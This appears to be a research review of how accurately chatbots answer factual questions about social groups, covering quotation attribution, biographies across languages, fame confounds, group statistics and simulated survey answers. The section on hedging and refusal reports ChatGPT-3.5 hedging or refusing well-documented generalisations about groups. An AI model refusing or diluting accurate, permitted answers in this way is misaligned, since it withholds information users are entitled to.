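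Giving the models the right answer removed most of the difference. In another version of the test, the input included five quotations with their authors, including the quotation in question. When asked directly, the models named the right author almost every time. When asked about the context, GPT-5.1 failed to name the right author for 3.6 percent of white men's quotations and 3.9 percent of Black women's. The gap persisted in some weaker models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which failed for 15.1 and 25.6 percent. A chatbot that finds the correct name through web search might therefore treat authors more equally.

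Errors in the datasets are unlikely to have produced the gaps. The researchers took race and gender from Wikidata where they could. Wikidata didn't list a race for most authors, so the researchers asked two language models and kept only the authors on whom both agreed. They then checked 200 authors by hand and found two with a wrong label. They also checked 200 quotations and found two credited to the wrong person. Both error rates are 1 percent, and with samples of this size the true rates are probably below 4 percent. Errors at that level could not create a 10-point gap unless nearly all of them affected one group.

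### Where the person comes from and which language the question is in

A chatbot might do badly on a question in Swahili about a Kenyan politician either because it has little information about Kenyan politicians or because it works poorly in Swahili. Testers have to vary the person and the language independently to separate these two causes.

Chataigner and colleagues varied only the language, asking six open models released in 2024 or earlier for biographies of the same 485 people in 19 languages. All of these people had Wikipedia pages in all 19 languages, and a large share were American. The researchers translated the answers and checked them against English Wikipedia, which supported 72 percent of the claims in the English biographies. The figure was 69 percent for languages with a lot of online text, such as French and Japanese, 61 percent for a middle group that includes Turkish and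 Hindi, and 48 percent for languages with little online text, such as Tamil and Swahili. The biographies were also shorter in the last group, averaging 34 claims compared with 82 in English.

The people were the same in every language, so their origin can't explain these differences. Short Wikipedia articles in some languages can't explain them either, because the researchers checked every biography against English Wikipedia. When they used each language's own Wikipedia instead, the middle group's score dropped from 61 to 48 percent, which would have exaggerated the gap. GPT-4 translated the answers and a small Mistral model checked them, so translation and judging may still have added errors in some languages.

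For the languages with the least online text, the score rose from 48 to 57 percent when the researchers wrote the request in English and asked for an answer in one of those languages.

Shafayat and colleagues varied both language and origin. They asked GPT-4 in nine languages for biographies of the people who led their countries in 2015, and again used English Wikipedia as the reference. Four of the languages show the pattern. Each row compares leaders from different continents in one language, and each column compares languages for the same leaders:

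| Language | African leaders | American leaders | Asian leaders | European leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.7% | 63.2% | 61.3% | 60.7% |
| Swahili | 64.3% | 63.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| Arabic | 49.3% | 55.9% | 48.5% | 52.2% |
| Chinese | 45.3% | 50.2% | 47.9% | 51.4% |

In English, scores for leaders from the four continents (counting North and South America as one) were within 2.5 points of each other, and scores for European leaders were no higher than for African leaders. Language made a much larger difference. For African leaders, the score fell from 60.7 percent in English to 45.3 percent in Chinese. Scores were highest for leaders from the Americas in six of the nine languages, but often by a small margin.

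GPT-4 did about as well in Swahili as in English, so the amount of online text in a language does not fully predict the results. A comparison of national leaders also provides little evidence about less prominent people, such as mayors, who may have no English Wikipedia page.

Tests that cover more than leaders have found larger regional differences. *ListQA* (2026), a test in which models list facts from Wikipedia, found that every family of models did worst on African and Asian content. Its questions cover facts of all kinds, 78 percent of them are about North America, and its regional comparison does not adjust for how well known each subject is. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on rarely documented facts, also reports that models accurately recall people and events well known in rich Western countries, but omit or invent their counterparts elsewhere.

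ADAM, the biography test by Cekinmez and colleagues, has the widest geographic range. The researchers chose about 1,650 people, including some from every country, and sorted each country's candidates into three levels of popularity by English Wikipedia page views. A language model wrote multiple-choice questions about each person, in English and in the main language of the person's birthplace. The researchers tested GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small open models, with and without records from their database of biographies.

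Without database records, all four models did better on the most popular people than on the least popular, in both languages, by 6 to 27 percentage points on questions that needed only factual recall. This probably understates the effect of fame, because the researchers picked the most viewed person from each cluster of similar people at the lowest level of popularity. When they supplied the records, every model did about as well on the least popular people as on the most popular, or better. The records came from the same database as the questions, so this is a best case for chatbots that search for information.

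ADAM also found that GPT-4 and Gemini, at least, recalled facts modestly better when questions were in the local language. This need not contradict the 19-language study, because Chataigner and colleagues asked about the same largely American list in every language, while ADAM matched the language to the person. Kenyan newspapers probably contain more about a Kenyan politician than American ones do. With the database records, the advantage largely disappeared.

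ADAM shows that fame affects accuracy. Its sample is worldwide, but it does not give separate results by region or gender, so it does not show whether chatbots are equally accurate about equally famous people from different regions.

### Can fame explain the gaps?

If models make more errors about obscure people, a group with fewer famous members will have a higher error rate even if the models treat everyone at the same level of fame alike. Suppose a chatbot answers one question about each of 100 majority politicians and 100 politicians from the invented Velian minority. It is wrong about 5 percent of famous politicians and 30 percent of obscure ones, whichever group they belong to. Of the majority politicians, 80 are famous, but only 40 of the Velians are:

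| | Majority politicians | Velian politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Errors about famous people | 5% of 80 = 4 | 5% of 40 = 2 |
| Errors about obscure people | 30% of 20 = 6 | 30% of 60 = 18 |
| Overall error rate | 10% | 20% |

The error rate for Velians is twice as high as for majority politicians, but the rates are the same when only famous politicians or only obscure ones are compared. Testers can check whether fame explains a real gap by comparing equally famous people, or by calculating what each group's error rate would be if both had the same share of famous members.

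Rhue and colleagues did neither, but they counted Google search results for the prize winners. Female Nobel winners had 260 percent more results on average than male winners, and GPT-3.5 missed fewer of them. Female Oscar winners had 17 percent fewer results than male winners, and GPT-3.5 missed more of them. Both times, GPT-3.5 did better on the group with more results, which fits the fame explanation. But two comparisons of averages are weak evidence, and a few extremely famous women, such as Marie Curie, could account for much of the Nobel average.

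Samples from Wikipedia can have a similar imbalance. *Women Through the Glass Ceiling* (2016) found that women with Wikipedia pages were on average more notable than men with pages, possibly because women have to achieve more to get one. A test that samples men and women from Wikipedia may compare better-known women with lesser-known men, which could hide a gap in chatbot accuracy.

A person's profession can mislead testers in the same way. Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy*, tested question-answering systems that preceded today's chatbots. On one set of questions taken from web searches, a system was right about women 82 percent of the time and about men 71 percent. Many of the questions about women concerned entertainers, and the system did well on entertainment. After the researchers adjusted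 for profession, the wording of the question and whether the person had appeared more than twice in the training questions, gender had no significant effect. They warn that real gaps could have gone unnoticed, because fewer than a quarter of the questions across the datasets were about women. For example, they could conclude almost nothing about women scientists from their data.

Of these studies, only the quotation test matched people by fame before comparing groups. Before matching, the most prominent groups had more than three times as many search results as the least prominent. Berman and colleagues took each author from the smallest group and looked for authors in the other groups with similar numbers of search results, then used the same number of quotations from each. The models still did better on white authors, especially white men.

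Search results are an imperfect measure of fame because they include other people with the same name. The researchers therefore counted how often each name appears in Dolma, a large public collection of training text. The two measures agreed closely, with correlations of 0.85 in the first dataset and 0.77 in the second (1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers also checked whether some groups' words circulate online without the author's name. For 3,188 quotations by Black and white authors, they counted search results that contained both the exact quotation and the author's name. The medians were similar, at 36 results for Black women and 33 for white men, yet the models identified Black women as the authors less often.

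These checks make fame an unlikely explanation for the gap between Black and white authors. The results for Asian and Latino authors are less certain, because Dolma counts include everyone who shares an author's name, and the search for names together with quotations covered only Black and white authors. If many Asian authors have common names, their counts would overstate their fame, and the test would have compared them with better-known white authors.

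Berman and colleagues did not match authors by profession or period. An athlete and a philosopher may have the same number of search results, but people quote the philosopher more often, and a model may guess a philosopher's name from the style of a sentence. The remaining gap of about 10 points shows that search counts do not explain the difference, but it doesn't show that the models respond to race itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

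### Is a gap caused by fame a form of bias?

One view is that a gap due entirely to fame doesn't show that the model is biased. In the example of the politicians, the model is no more likely to be wrong about an obscure Velian than about an obscure member of the majority, and it would make the same errors if its training text never mentioned anyone's ethnicity. Training it to treat ethnic groups more equally would not help, because it already treats them equally. It would be better for a developer to give it more information about obscure people, or train it to abstain when it has little information about someone.

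The opposing view is that the gap harms the group whatever its cause. Someone who asks about a Velian politician gets a false answer twice as often, whether the cause is the politician's ethnicity or thin press coverage. Fame may itself be a product of discrimination. Newspapers may have ignored Velian politicians for decades, for example, and Wikipedia has similar gaps in coverage. Adjusting for fame would then remove part of the unfairness the test was meant to find. Berman and colleagues make a similar argument for not matching authors by how often their names appear with their quotations. If people quote Black writers without credit more often than white writers, that difference is part of the problem.

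Each view is right about a different question. The unadjusted error rate shows how often people receive false information about a group, so it is the better measure of harm. The rate among equally famous people helps identify the cause, so it is more useful for choosing a remedy. If only the adjusted rate is published, a test could show no gap for the Velians, even though one in five answers about them is wrong.

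A gap caused by fame can be reduced without targeting the group. If better search cut the chatbot's error rate for obscure politicians from 30 to 15 percent, its overall error rate would fall from 10 to 7 percent for the majority and from 20 to 11 percent for the Velians. The gap would shrink from 10 percentage points to 4. The same improvement might not close the gap in the quotation test, where the quoted authors already had similar numbers of search results.

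## Do chatbots know the statistics about social groups?

The answer to "Which racial group has the lowest life expectancy in the United States?" is a group claim that can usually be settled with official figures. When researchers asked six models from 2024 and earlier to compare American women and men on such measures, most of the models were right more than nine times in ten. When the models had to pick one of four racial groups, they were right about half the time. A model that ranks groups correctly can still get the numbers wrong, and accuracy on numbers depends heavily on the country. Three leading models from 2026 correctly answered at least two-thirds of questions about British and American statistics, but less than a third of the same questions about Nigeria.

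### Highest and lowest

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, collected 19 American statistics, including unemployment, homeownership, educational attainment, obesity and life expectancy. For each one, they gave the model a definition and asked which group has the highest value in America, then which has the lowest. The answer options were male and female for questions about gender, and Asian, Black, Hispanic and white for questions about race. They asked every question three times.

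| Model | Gender (guessing scores 50%) | Race (guessing scores 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91.1% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 96.7% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4% | 44.4% |
| WizardLM-2 | 96.7% | 44.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.4% | 39.8% |

Every model did much worse on race than on gender. The differences between models are less reliable, because the test is small. It has 30 gender questions, based on 15 statistics, and 36 race questions, based on 18. The researchers set the models to give their most probable answer each time, so the three repeats added little new information. If the 36 race questions are independent, the 95 percent interval for GPT-4o's score on them runs from about 38 to 71 percent. Its 10-point lead over Gemini is a difference of fewer than four questions. GPT-3.5 did only slightly better than guessing.

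All six models are now old. The version published in November 2025 has a new title, *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins*, but the project's code page, UCLA NLP's *Fact-or-Fair* (2025), lists the same scores and no newer models.

### Why the race scores are lower

Having four options instead of two explains only a small part of the difference. To find the highest of four groups, a model has to rank the right one above each of the other three. If GPT-4o compared any two racial groups as reliably as it compared women and men, and its mistakes were independent, it would be right about 87 percent of the time (0.956³), but it scored 54.6 percent.

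The gender questions may also have been easy because their answers depend less on the place, the year and the definition than rankings of American racial groups do. Women live longer than men in nearly every country and year, for instance, so a model can rank them correctly without knowing any American figure.

Huang and colleagues suggest that models scored worse on race because organisations define racial groups differently. Their answer key combines Asian Americans with Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, whom many agencies count separately, and the list of options omits American Indians. A model that had learned an agency's finer categories might therefore be marked wrong for an answer that is correct under those categories.

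Dates cause a similar problem, because the questions name no year and the answer key's sources date from 2019 to 2024. The group with the highest rate of COVID-19 deaths, for example, could change from year to year. The researchers calculated that rate by dividing deaths by population and mention no adjustment for age. Health agencies often publish age-adjusted rates, and a group with many elderly members can rank first on the unadjusted rate but not on the adjusted one.

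Some of the other calculations are odd enough to cast doubt on the answer key. The paper defines voter turnout as the share of eligible voters who take part in elections, but describes the calculation as eligible voters divided by population. That would measure the share of a group that is allowed to vote, which is low for groups with many children or non-citizens, regardless of how many eligible members vote. For obesity, the researchers averaged the rates of all the states, which gives Wyoming as much weight as California unless they weighted the average by population.

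So some of the models' answers that were marked wrong may be correct answers to a slightly different question. The published scores don't show how many. A better version of the test would state the year, the source and the definition of each group in the question, and leave out rankings that differ between agencies.

### What the "crime rate" counts

The crime question is the most sensitive one in the test, and its data source is unclear. The paper defines the crime rate as reported crimes divided by population, but describes the calculation as offenders divided by population. These quantities differ because police record many crimes without learning who committed them. The paper cites the FBI's *Crime in the U.S.* for 2019 but names no table.

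The likely source is an FBI table, *Arrests by Race and Ethnicity, 2019*, which counts arrests. Someone whom police arrested three times appears in it three times, and someone whom a court later acquitted stays in it. The figures reflect where and whom the police arrest as well as who breaks the law. They also cover far more than the offences most people have in mind when they ask about crime. Of the 6.8 million arrests, 5 percent were for violent crimes and 11 percent for property crimes such as burglary and theft, while drug offences and drunk driving made up 25 percent. The racial shares vary greatly by offence:

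| Offence | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All arrests | 69.4% | 26.6% | 1.3% |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 45.8% | 51.2% | 1.0% |
| Drunk driving | 81.5% | 14.1% | 2.0% |

Hispanic people are missing from these columns because the FBI records Hispanic origin separately from race. A Hispanic man whom the police listed as white is therefore counted in both the white and the Hispanic arrests. Police forces that reported Hispanic origin made 5.9 million of the arrests, and 19.1 percent of those were of Hispanic people. The table alone can't supply arrest rates for four separate groups. The US Department of Justice's *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* therefore estimates separate figures for non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black and Hispanic people by combining the FBI's arrest table with records of individual incidents.

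The overlap probably doesn't affect the answers in this test, because Black Americans have the highest overall arrest rate of the four groups and Asian Americans the lowest, by margins too wide for the double counting to reverse. But the double counting would badly distort any figure for white or Hispanic people. Presenting arrest rates as crime rates is a separate mistake, and a chatbot's answers to multiple-choice questions can't show whether it makes it.

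### Must a fair chatbot be less accurate?

Huang and colleagues also claim to prove that factual accuracy and fairness conflict. The proof uses a measure of how evenly a model spreads its answers over the options, based on entropy. If *p* is the share of answers that name a given group and *k* is the number of options, then:

> Evenness = −(sum of p × log p over all options) ÷ log k

A model that always names the same group scores 0, and one that names every group equally often scores 1. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a share *a* of the time. Its answers are as even as they can be if it divides its wrong answers equally among the other options, so each of those gets (1 − a) ÷ (k − 1). Putting these shares into the formula gives the upper limit:

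> Maximum evenness = −[a × log a + (1 − a) × log((1 − a) ÷ (k − 1))] ÷ log k

With four options and 55 percent accuracy, evenness can be at most about 0.85, which happens when each wrong option gets 15 percent of the answers. The maximum falls to 0.31 at 90 percent accuracy and to zero at 100 percent.

The mathematics is right, but accuracy and fairness conflict only if fairness means spreading answers evenly across groups. Few people would want that when a question has one true answer. If a chatbot names a different group each time someone asks which has the lowest life expectancy, it helps neither the person asking nor the group with the shortest lives. If fairness means being equally accurate about every group, the two don't conflict, because a model that is always right is equally accurate about all of them.

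The limit doesn't explain the low race scores either. GPT-4o's evenness on the race questions was 0.035, far below 0.85, because it nearly always gave the same answer when the researchers repeated a question. At that level, the formula would allow it to be right about 99 percent of the time. Its low scores therefore came from repeating wrong answers or from disagreements with the answer key, not from varying its answers to include every group.

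Huang and colleagues designed their fairness score for imagined situations, not for factual questions, where they do not expect answers to be spread evenly across groups. In one situation, a supermarket guard must judge which of four people is least likely to have been shoplifting. The description distinguishes the four only by age, gender and race, so there is no good reason to pick one over another. GPT-4o scored 97 out of 100 for fairness in these situations, so a model can state group statistics without using them to judge individuals.

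The fairness score combines evenness with a second component, which rewards a model for answering the "highest" and "lowest" questions the same way. If the score were applied to factual questions, a chatbot that named Asian Americans both times would get a perfect score, although at least one of its answers would be false.

Facts and fairness can conflict when a model applies what it knows about a group to one person. In some test scenarios, researchers first told GPT-4o which race has the highest rate. The model then picked the person from that race about 50 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Models can also make the opposite mistake and add diversity that is historically inaccurate. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Vikings and Asian Nazis, and Google suspended the feature.

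Both mistakes come from misjudging the kind of question the user asked, and newer tests check for this directly. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses 1,819 items that compare Black and white people or women and men. The correct answer to 1,121 of them depends on recognising a difference between the groups, such as a factual or legal one. The other 698 require treating the groups alike, so a model that always did this would get most items wrong.

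### A correct ranking with a wrong number

Questions about the highest and lowest groups also miss errors of size. Suppose that unemployment in Ilka Torvan's country is 5.2 percent among the Velian minority and 4.8 percent among the majority, and two chatbots give these figures:

| | True figure | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velian unemployment | 5.2% | 20% | 4.9% |
| Majority unemployment | 4.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
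| Gap | 0.4 points | 15.2 points | −0.1 points |
| Names the right group as highest | | Yes | No |
| Average relative error | 0 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

Chatbot A would pass a ranking test, although it makes the gap 38 times as large as it is. Chatbot B would fail, although both of its figures are nearly right. The last row uses the formula from *WorldBench*, a test of national statistics:

> Relative error = difference between the answer and the true figure ÷ the larger of the two

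For A's Velian figure, this is (20 − 5.2) ÷ 20, or 0.74. The result is always between 0 and 1. An answer that is half or double the true figure scores 0.5, and one that is ten times the true figure scores 0.9.

Relative error can be averaged across statistics as different as population and unemployment, but it has drawbacks. An answer a hundred times too high scores 0.99, barely worse than the 0.9 for an answer ten times too high. The measure is also severe for small rates. Answering 2 percent when the truth is 1 percent scores 0.5, the same as answering 80 percent when the truth is 40 percent. A tester interested in group differences should also score the gap between the groups, because two modest errors in opposite directions can double or reverse it.

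Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether models know statistics about groups of Americans. They used ten datasets, including the Census Bureau's annual survey, health surveys, labour statistics and FBI arrests. One question was "What is the probability that a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?", with answers in bands of five percentage points. A score of 0 means the model's figures are no closer to the truth than treating every outcome as equally likely, and 100 means they are statistically indistinguishable from the dataset's.

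The best model averaged 41 when the questions involved one characteristic, such as age or race, and 33 when they combined two to five. The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and took the percentages from the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no". This method gave lower scores, 22 and 17, but it is less like what users do because it doesn't ask the model for a figure.

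Models did best on arrests by sex and race, census questions about work and income, and the sex or race of people in particular jobs and degree courses. The government publishes most of these figures as ready-made tables, but the researchers found no sign that the models had memorised them.

The models knew little about differences between groups. For 63 of the questions that combined several characteristics, Plečko and colleagues calculated the score for simply giving the national average for everybody. For diabetes, that would mean giving the same rate for a slim 20-year-old and an obese 70-year-old. This method scored 46, and none of the models clearly beat it. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on these questions, but both date from early 2025.

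### Figures about the people of different countries

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 World Bank statistics about roughly 200 countries. Some of the statistics describe people, such as unemployment, deaths in childbirth and the share of women in parliament. Others cover subjects like farmland and carbon emissions. Each model received 2,225 questions. The researchers compared each answer with the average of the past three years' figures. They excluded abstentions and any other replies from which their software could not extract a number.

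| Countries | Average relative error |
|---|---|
| North America | 0.316 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.321 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.461 |
| High-income countries | 0.346 |
| Low-income countries | 0.480 |

The error for Sub-Saharan Africa was about 1.5 times as high as for North America, and the error for low-income countries was about 1.4 times as high as for high-income ones. An error of 0.461 means, for example, an answer 46 percent below the true figure or 86 percent above it. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all rich, and the 15 with the highest were all poor. Averages over the 20 models, many of them small, understate how accurate the best ones were. The most accurate model had an error of 0.19. But every model's error was at least 0.1 higher for some regions than for others.

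Mentioning a source did not make an answer more reliable. The 650 replies that referred to the World Bank had an average error of 0.465, and one was wrong by almost exactly a factor of ten. Many models were also out of date. For 13 of the 20, the answers fitted the figures for 2021 better than those for any other year.

The models in that test are obsolete, but a test from November 2026 found a larger gap. For *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026), native speakers and statisticians at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the national fertility rate. The researchers asked the same questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States, in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. Claude Opus 5 graded the answers, accepting rounded figures and marking refusals and materially different figures wrong.

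In English, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 each answered 28 percent of the Nigerian questions correctly, and Grok 4.6 answered 29 percent. The three scored between 66 and 79 percent on the British and American questions. Language mattered less than country. Across all eight models tested, accuracy on the Nigerian questions averaged about 20 percent in English and 11 percent in Yorùbá. Allowing the models to answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language made almost no difference, so they apparently didn't know the facts.

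The gap is too large to be chance, but the design may exaggerate it. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 came from a single survey report, so a model that had not learned that report would fail most of the test. An AI research assistant found the British and American answers, which the question writers then checked. Figures that one AI system can easily find may be ones that other systems have already learned. Claude Opus 5 also graded the answers, including its own, and no human checked its grades, though it did no better than its two closest rivals on the Nigerian questions.

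Afolabi and colleagues argue that a country's prominence online can't explain the result, because models did equally well on Britain and the United States even though far more text is about the United States. This is weak evidence, since both countries' statistics appear in many news reports and textbooks. The amount of text may matter a great deal for a country with much less coverage. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that models estimated national survey results more accurately for countries with higher incomes and wider internet access, although income accounted for at most 27 percent of the variation.

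Models seem to be less accurate on numbers than on other facts about the same places. When Afolabi and colleagues extended their test to all 54 African countries, the model they considered best correctly answered 98 percent of the questions about politics and 96 percent of those about culture, but only 26 percent of those about statistics. The political and cultural questions may have covered better-known facts. But the researchers cite a similar result from the United States, where accuracy on a test called LocalBench was 56.8 percent for descriptive questions about counties and less than 15.5 percent for numerical ones. A chatbot that describes a country's government and customs correctly may still be wrong about its poverty or unemployment rate.

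Web search can fix many of these errors when someone has published the figure. Moayeri and colleagues tested one model from the company Cohere with and without search. Search cut the average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and the gap in error between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. It didn't help GPT-4.1 on 11 of Plečko and colleagues' questions, where the model scored zero with and without it. Those questions combined several characteristics, and few web pages give a rate for, say, 45-year-old women of a certain weight who don't smoke. To answer them, a chatbot would have to find the original survey data and calculate the rate itself.

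## Are chatbots' generalisations about groups accurate?

Chatbots often describe groups in generics, such as "immigrants work low-wage jobs", and researchers have no agreed way to mark such sentences true or false. Figures for what groups think are easier to check because they can be compared with survey results. Models often get the size of group differences badly wrong. The differences were typically two to four times too large in one 2026 study, and about a fifth of their real size in another. Both studies asked models to answer as members of a group, which is a different task from answering questions about the group.

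### What a generic claims

"Birds can fly" is true even though penguins can't. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues explain in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* that a generalisation like this, called a generic, states no quantity and stays true despite exceptions. People also accept generics whether the trait is common or rare. Most would agree that birds fly, which nearly all species do, and that sharks are dangerous, although few sharks ever hurt anyone.

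Suppose that 35 percent of Velian workers in Ilka Torvan's country have low-wage jobs, compared with 22 percent of other workers, and that Velians are 4 percent of the workforce. If a chatbot writes "Velians work low-wage jobs", a reader could take it in at least three ways:

| Reading | Real figure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Most Velian workers have low-wage jobs | 35% | False |
| Velian workers are more likely than others to have low-wage jobs | 35% against 22% | True |
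| Most low-wage workers are Velian | About 6% | False |

A codebook that counts a generic as true only when it fits more than half of the group would probably make "sharks are dangerous" false. Gustafsson (2023), in *Taking truth seriously*, argues that generics are too varied for any single account of how they work, which is a reason to doubt that any fixed threshold would be adequate. A tester can instead ask the chatbot what share of the group it means and check that figure.

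### Hedging and refusal

Some chatbots avoid generics about people. Zhu (2026), in *How should AI talk about us?*, found that ChatGPT-3.5 inconsistently hedged or refused them, even for patterns that Zhu considers well documented, such as "women are more likely to get attacked while walking alone at night".

Zhu argues that this caution can make answers less accurate and less informative, and can keep important social truths from users. If someone asks whether Velians earn less than other people and the chatbot replies that everyone's circumstances are different, the reply is true, but the user may conclude that there is no pay gap.

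Zhu's example also shows why a chatbot might need to qualify a generic. The sentence about women is unclear about whether the comparison is with men or with women who walk with others, and about what counts as an attack. Crime figures could support one reading and contradict another. A useful qualification would clarify such points, which "everyone is different" doesn't do.

The case for avoiding generics is that they may feed stereotypes. Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, in *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, set out four versions of this worry:

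- Generics suggest that a trait belongs to a group's nature, when the cause may be its circumstances.
- People accept generics about striking or dangerous traits even when few members of the group have them.
- People tend to treat "all Velians are poor" as true if they accept "Velians are poor".
- People accept a generic at a fairly low prevalence, but someone who hears it assumes a much higher one.

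The last effect would matter most for accuracy. A chatbot could write "Velians work low-wage jobs" based on the 35 percent figure, and a reader could conclude that nearly all of them do.

Neufeld and colleagues think the evidence against generics is weaker than many researchers assume. In a 2012 experiment, adults and young children read a picture book about an invented people called Zarpies. Those who read generics such as "Zarpies sleep in tall trees" were more likely to treat Zarpie traits as inborn than those who read about one Zarpie at a time. But in a 2021 study, generics and sentences beginning with "most" or "many" both led people to expect the same behaviour from a new Zarpie, and neither made them more likely to think the behaviour was inborn. Another study found that generics suggested an inborn nature mainly when the trait was biological, as in "men grow beards".

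If those later results are right, changing "Velians are" to "many Velians are" would help little. Giving the figures for both groups would help more, since readers could see from 35 against 22 percent that the groups differ and that most Velians don't fit the generalisation. Zhu proposes allowing generics about social groups when the chatbot also clarifies their scope.

No one knows how often current chatbots hedge or refuse. Zhu's paper is a case study of an obsolete model and produced no dataset from which to calculate a rate.

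### Models that prefer broad claims

Newer models tend to make the opposite error with scientific findings. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 192 laypeople and 240 people with postgraduate degrees rated 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "the study suggests". ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the same conclusions, 50 times each.

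Laypeople, psychologists, biomedical researchers and two chatbots rated how widely a conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". For generics, psychologists' ratings were 0.32 points lower than laypeople's and biomedical researchers' were 0.48 points lower, while ChatGPT-5's were 0.25 points higher and DeepSeek's were 0.53 points higher. Both chatbots also rated the generics as more credible than laypeople did, ChatGPT-5 by a full point.

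The researchers then asked which wording would best report a typical positive result. Among the human participants, 6 percent chose the bare generic and 64 percent chose "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52 percent of the time, often because that wording sounded confident and was easy to understand. DeepSeek mostly agreed with the humans.

This evidence is about science reporting, and only indirectly about social groups. One of the 18 conclusions was that autistic people spend more time on screens than others, but the main results combine it with claims about statins and vaccines. Rating a sentence is also a different task from writing one, and two other studies looked at what models write. Peters and Chin-Yee found that many models overgeneralised when summarising scientific papers, and that newer models tended to do worse. *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and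 LLM-generated Texts* (2026) found that texts by models were more generic than texts by people.

### Three ways to get a group difference wrong

Once a chatbot gives figures, testers can compare them with a survey. Suppose that 30 percent of Velians and 20 percent of the majority want the state to run the railways, and three models estimate these shares:

| | Velians | Majority | Gap | Average error per group |
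|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 30% | 20% | 10 points | |
| Model A | 60% | 15% | 45 points | 17.5 points |
| Model B | 25% | 25% | 0 points | 5 points |
| Model C | 50% | 40% | 10 points | 20 points |

Model A's gap is in the right direction but is 45 points instead of 10. A reader would think that most Velians hold a view that most of them reject. Model B has the smallest average error but shows no difference between the groups. Model C has the right gap, but its estimates are 20 points too high for every group.

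Tests have found all three faults. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found exaggeration like Model A's. They gave four models profiles of real respondents to the US General Social Survey or the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries in the version they used. Each profile included details such as age, sex and education, and the model had to predict that person's answer. The researchers then compared the predicted gap between the highest and lowest groups with the real gap.

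For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model tested, the median gap between groups was 2.3 times the real one in the American survey and 2.5 times in the international one. In the American survey, the share of people with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13 to 24 percent across seven political categories. Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in people's answers to that question, but up to 67 percent in the models' answers. In the international survey, people with different levels of education differ by less than 5 points on whether the government should provide for everyone, but in Sonnet's answers they differ by 74 points.

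Sonnet also picked the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the American comparisons and 72 percent of the international ones, so its generalisations could be wrong in direction as well as size.

The typical figures may be somewhat too high, because Chen and colleagues simulated only about 100 people per question but took the real shares from the full surveys. When several groups are small, chance tends to widen the gap between the highest and the lowest, though it would not turn a 5-point gap into a 74-point one.

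### Why another study found the opposite

In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) found that models understated most differences between groups. They used an American survey about economic inequality by the Pew Research Center and another about national identity. They gave models each person's demographic profile and eight of that person's earlier answers, then asked them to predict the person's answer to a new question. They counted only group differences of at least 5 points that were unlikely to be due to chance. For the median of 11 openly available models, the predicted differences were about a fifth of their real size.

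For example, white respondents were 20 points more likely than Black respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a government priority, but seven of the 11 models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven models put the figure higher for atheists.

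The models did much better on people's circumstances than on their opinions. The table shows how many of the real differences in the Pew survey each method reproduced:

| Subject | Real differences | Median language model | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances, such as savings and debts | 474 | 76% | 92% |
| Attitudes, such as views on government | 807 | 22% | 77% |

The statistical model had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to other people's answers to the same questions. Still, its results show that the profiles and earlier answers contained information that the language models did not use. The language models' errors were worst for religion and ethnic origin, where typical differences in attitudes almost disappeared. Larger models did better, but even the best, including commercial ones, reproduced only about 60 percent of all the differences in the Pew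 survey.

How researchers collect answers probably explains part of the contradiction. Suppose 55 percent of Velians and 45 percent of the majority support a policy. A model that gives the most likely answer for each person will answer yes for every Velian and no for everyone in the majority, which turns a 10-point gap into a 100-point one. Chen and colleagues' main results come from single answers like these. Wang, Shan and Ku used the probability the model assigned to each option, so a 55 percent chance counted as 55 percent.

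That can't be the whole explanation. When Chen and colleagues asked their models to write out a probability for each option, the overall spread of answers came much closer to the real one, but the models still tied opinions too tightly to demographics. The choice of comparisons also matters. Chen and colleagues included questions on which groups hardly differ, where a model can only exaggerate, while Wang, Shan and Ku left those out. Wang, Shan and Ku's models also saw each person's earlier answers, which may have drawn attention away from the person's group. The direction of the error therefore depends on the test, so a chatbot's figures can't be reliably corrected by assuming that it always exaggerates or always understates group differences.

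### Accurate on average, wrong about the difference

A model like Model B can score well if testers look only at average accuracy. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models with a baseline that gives every group the survey's average answer. The baseline was at least as accurate as the model in 157 of 164 test runs. The models' median accuracy score was 0.83, but their score for reproducing the pattern of group differences was 0.06.

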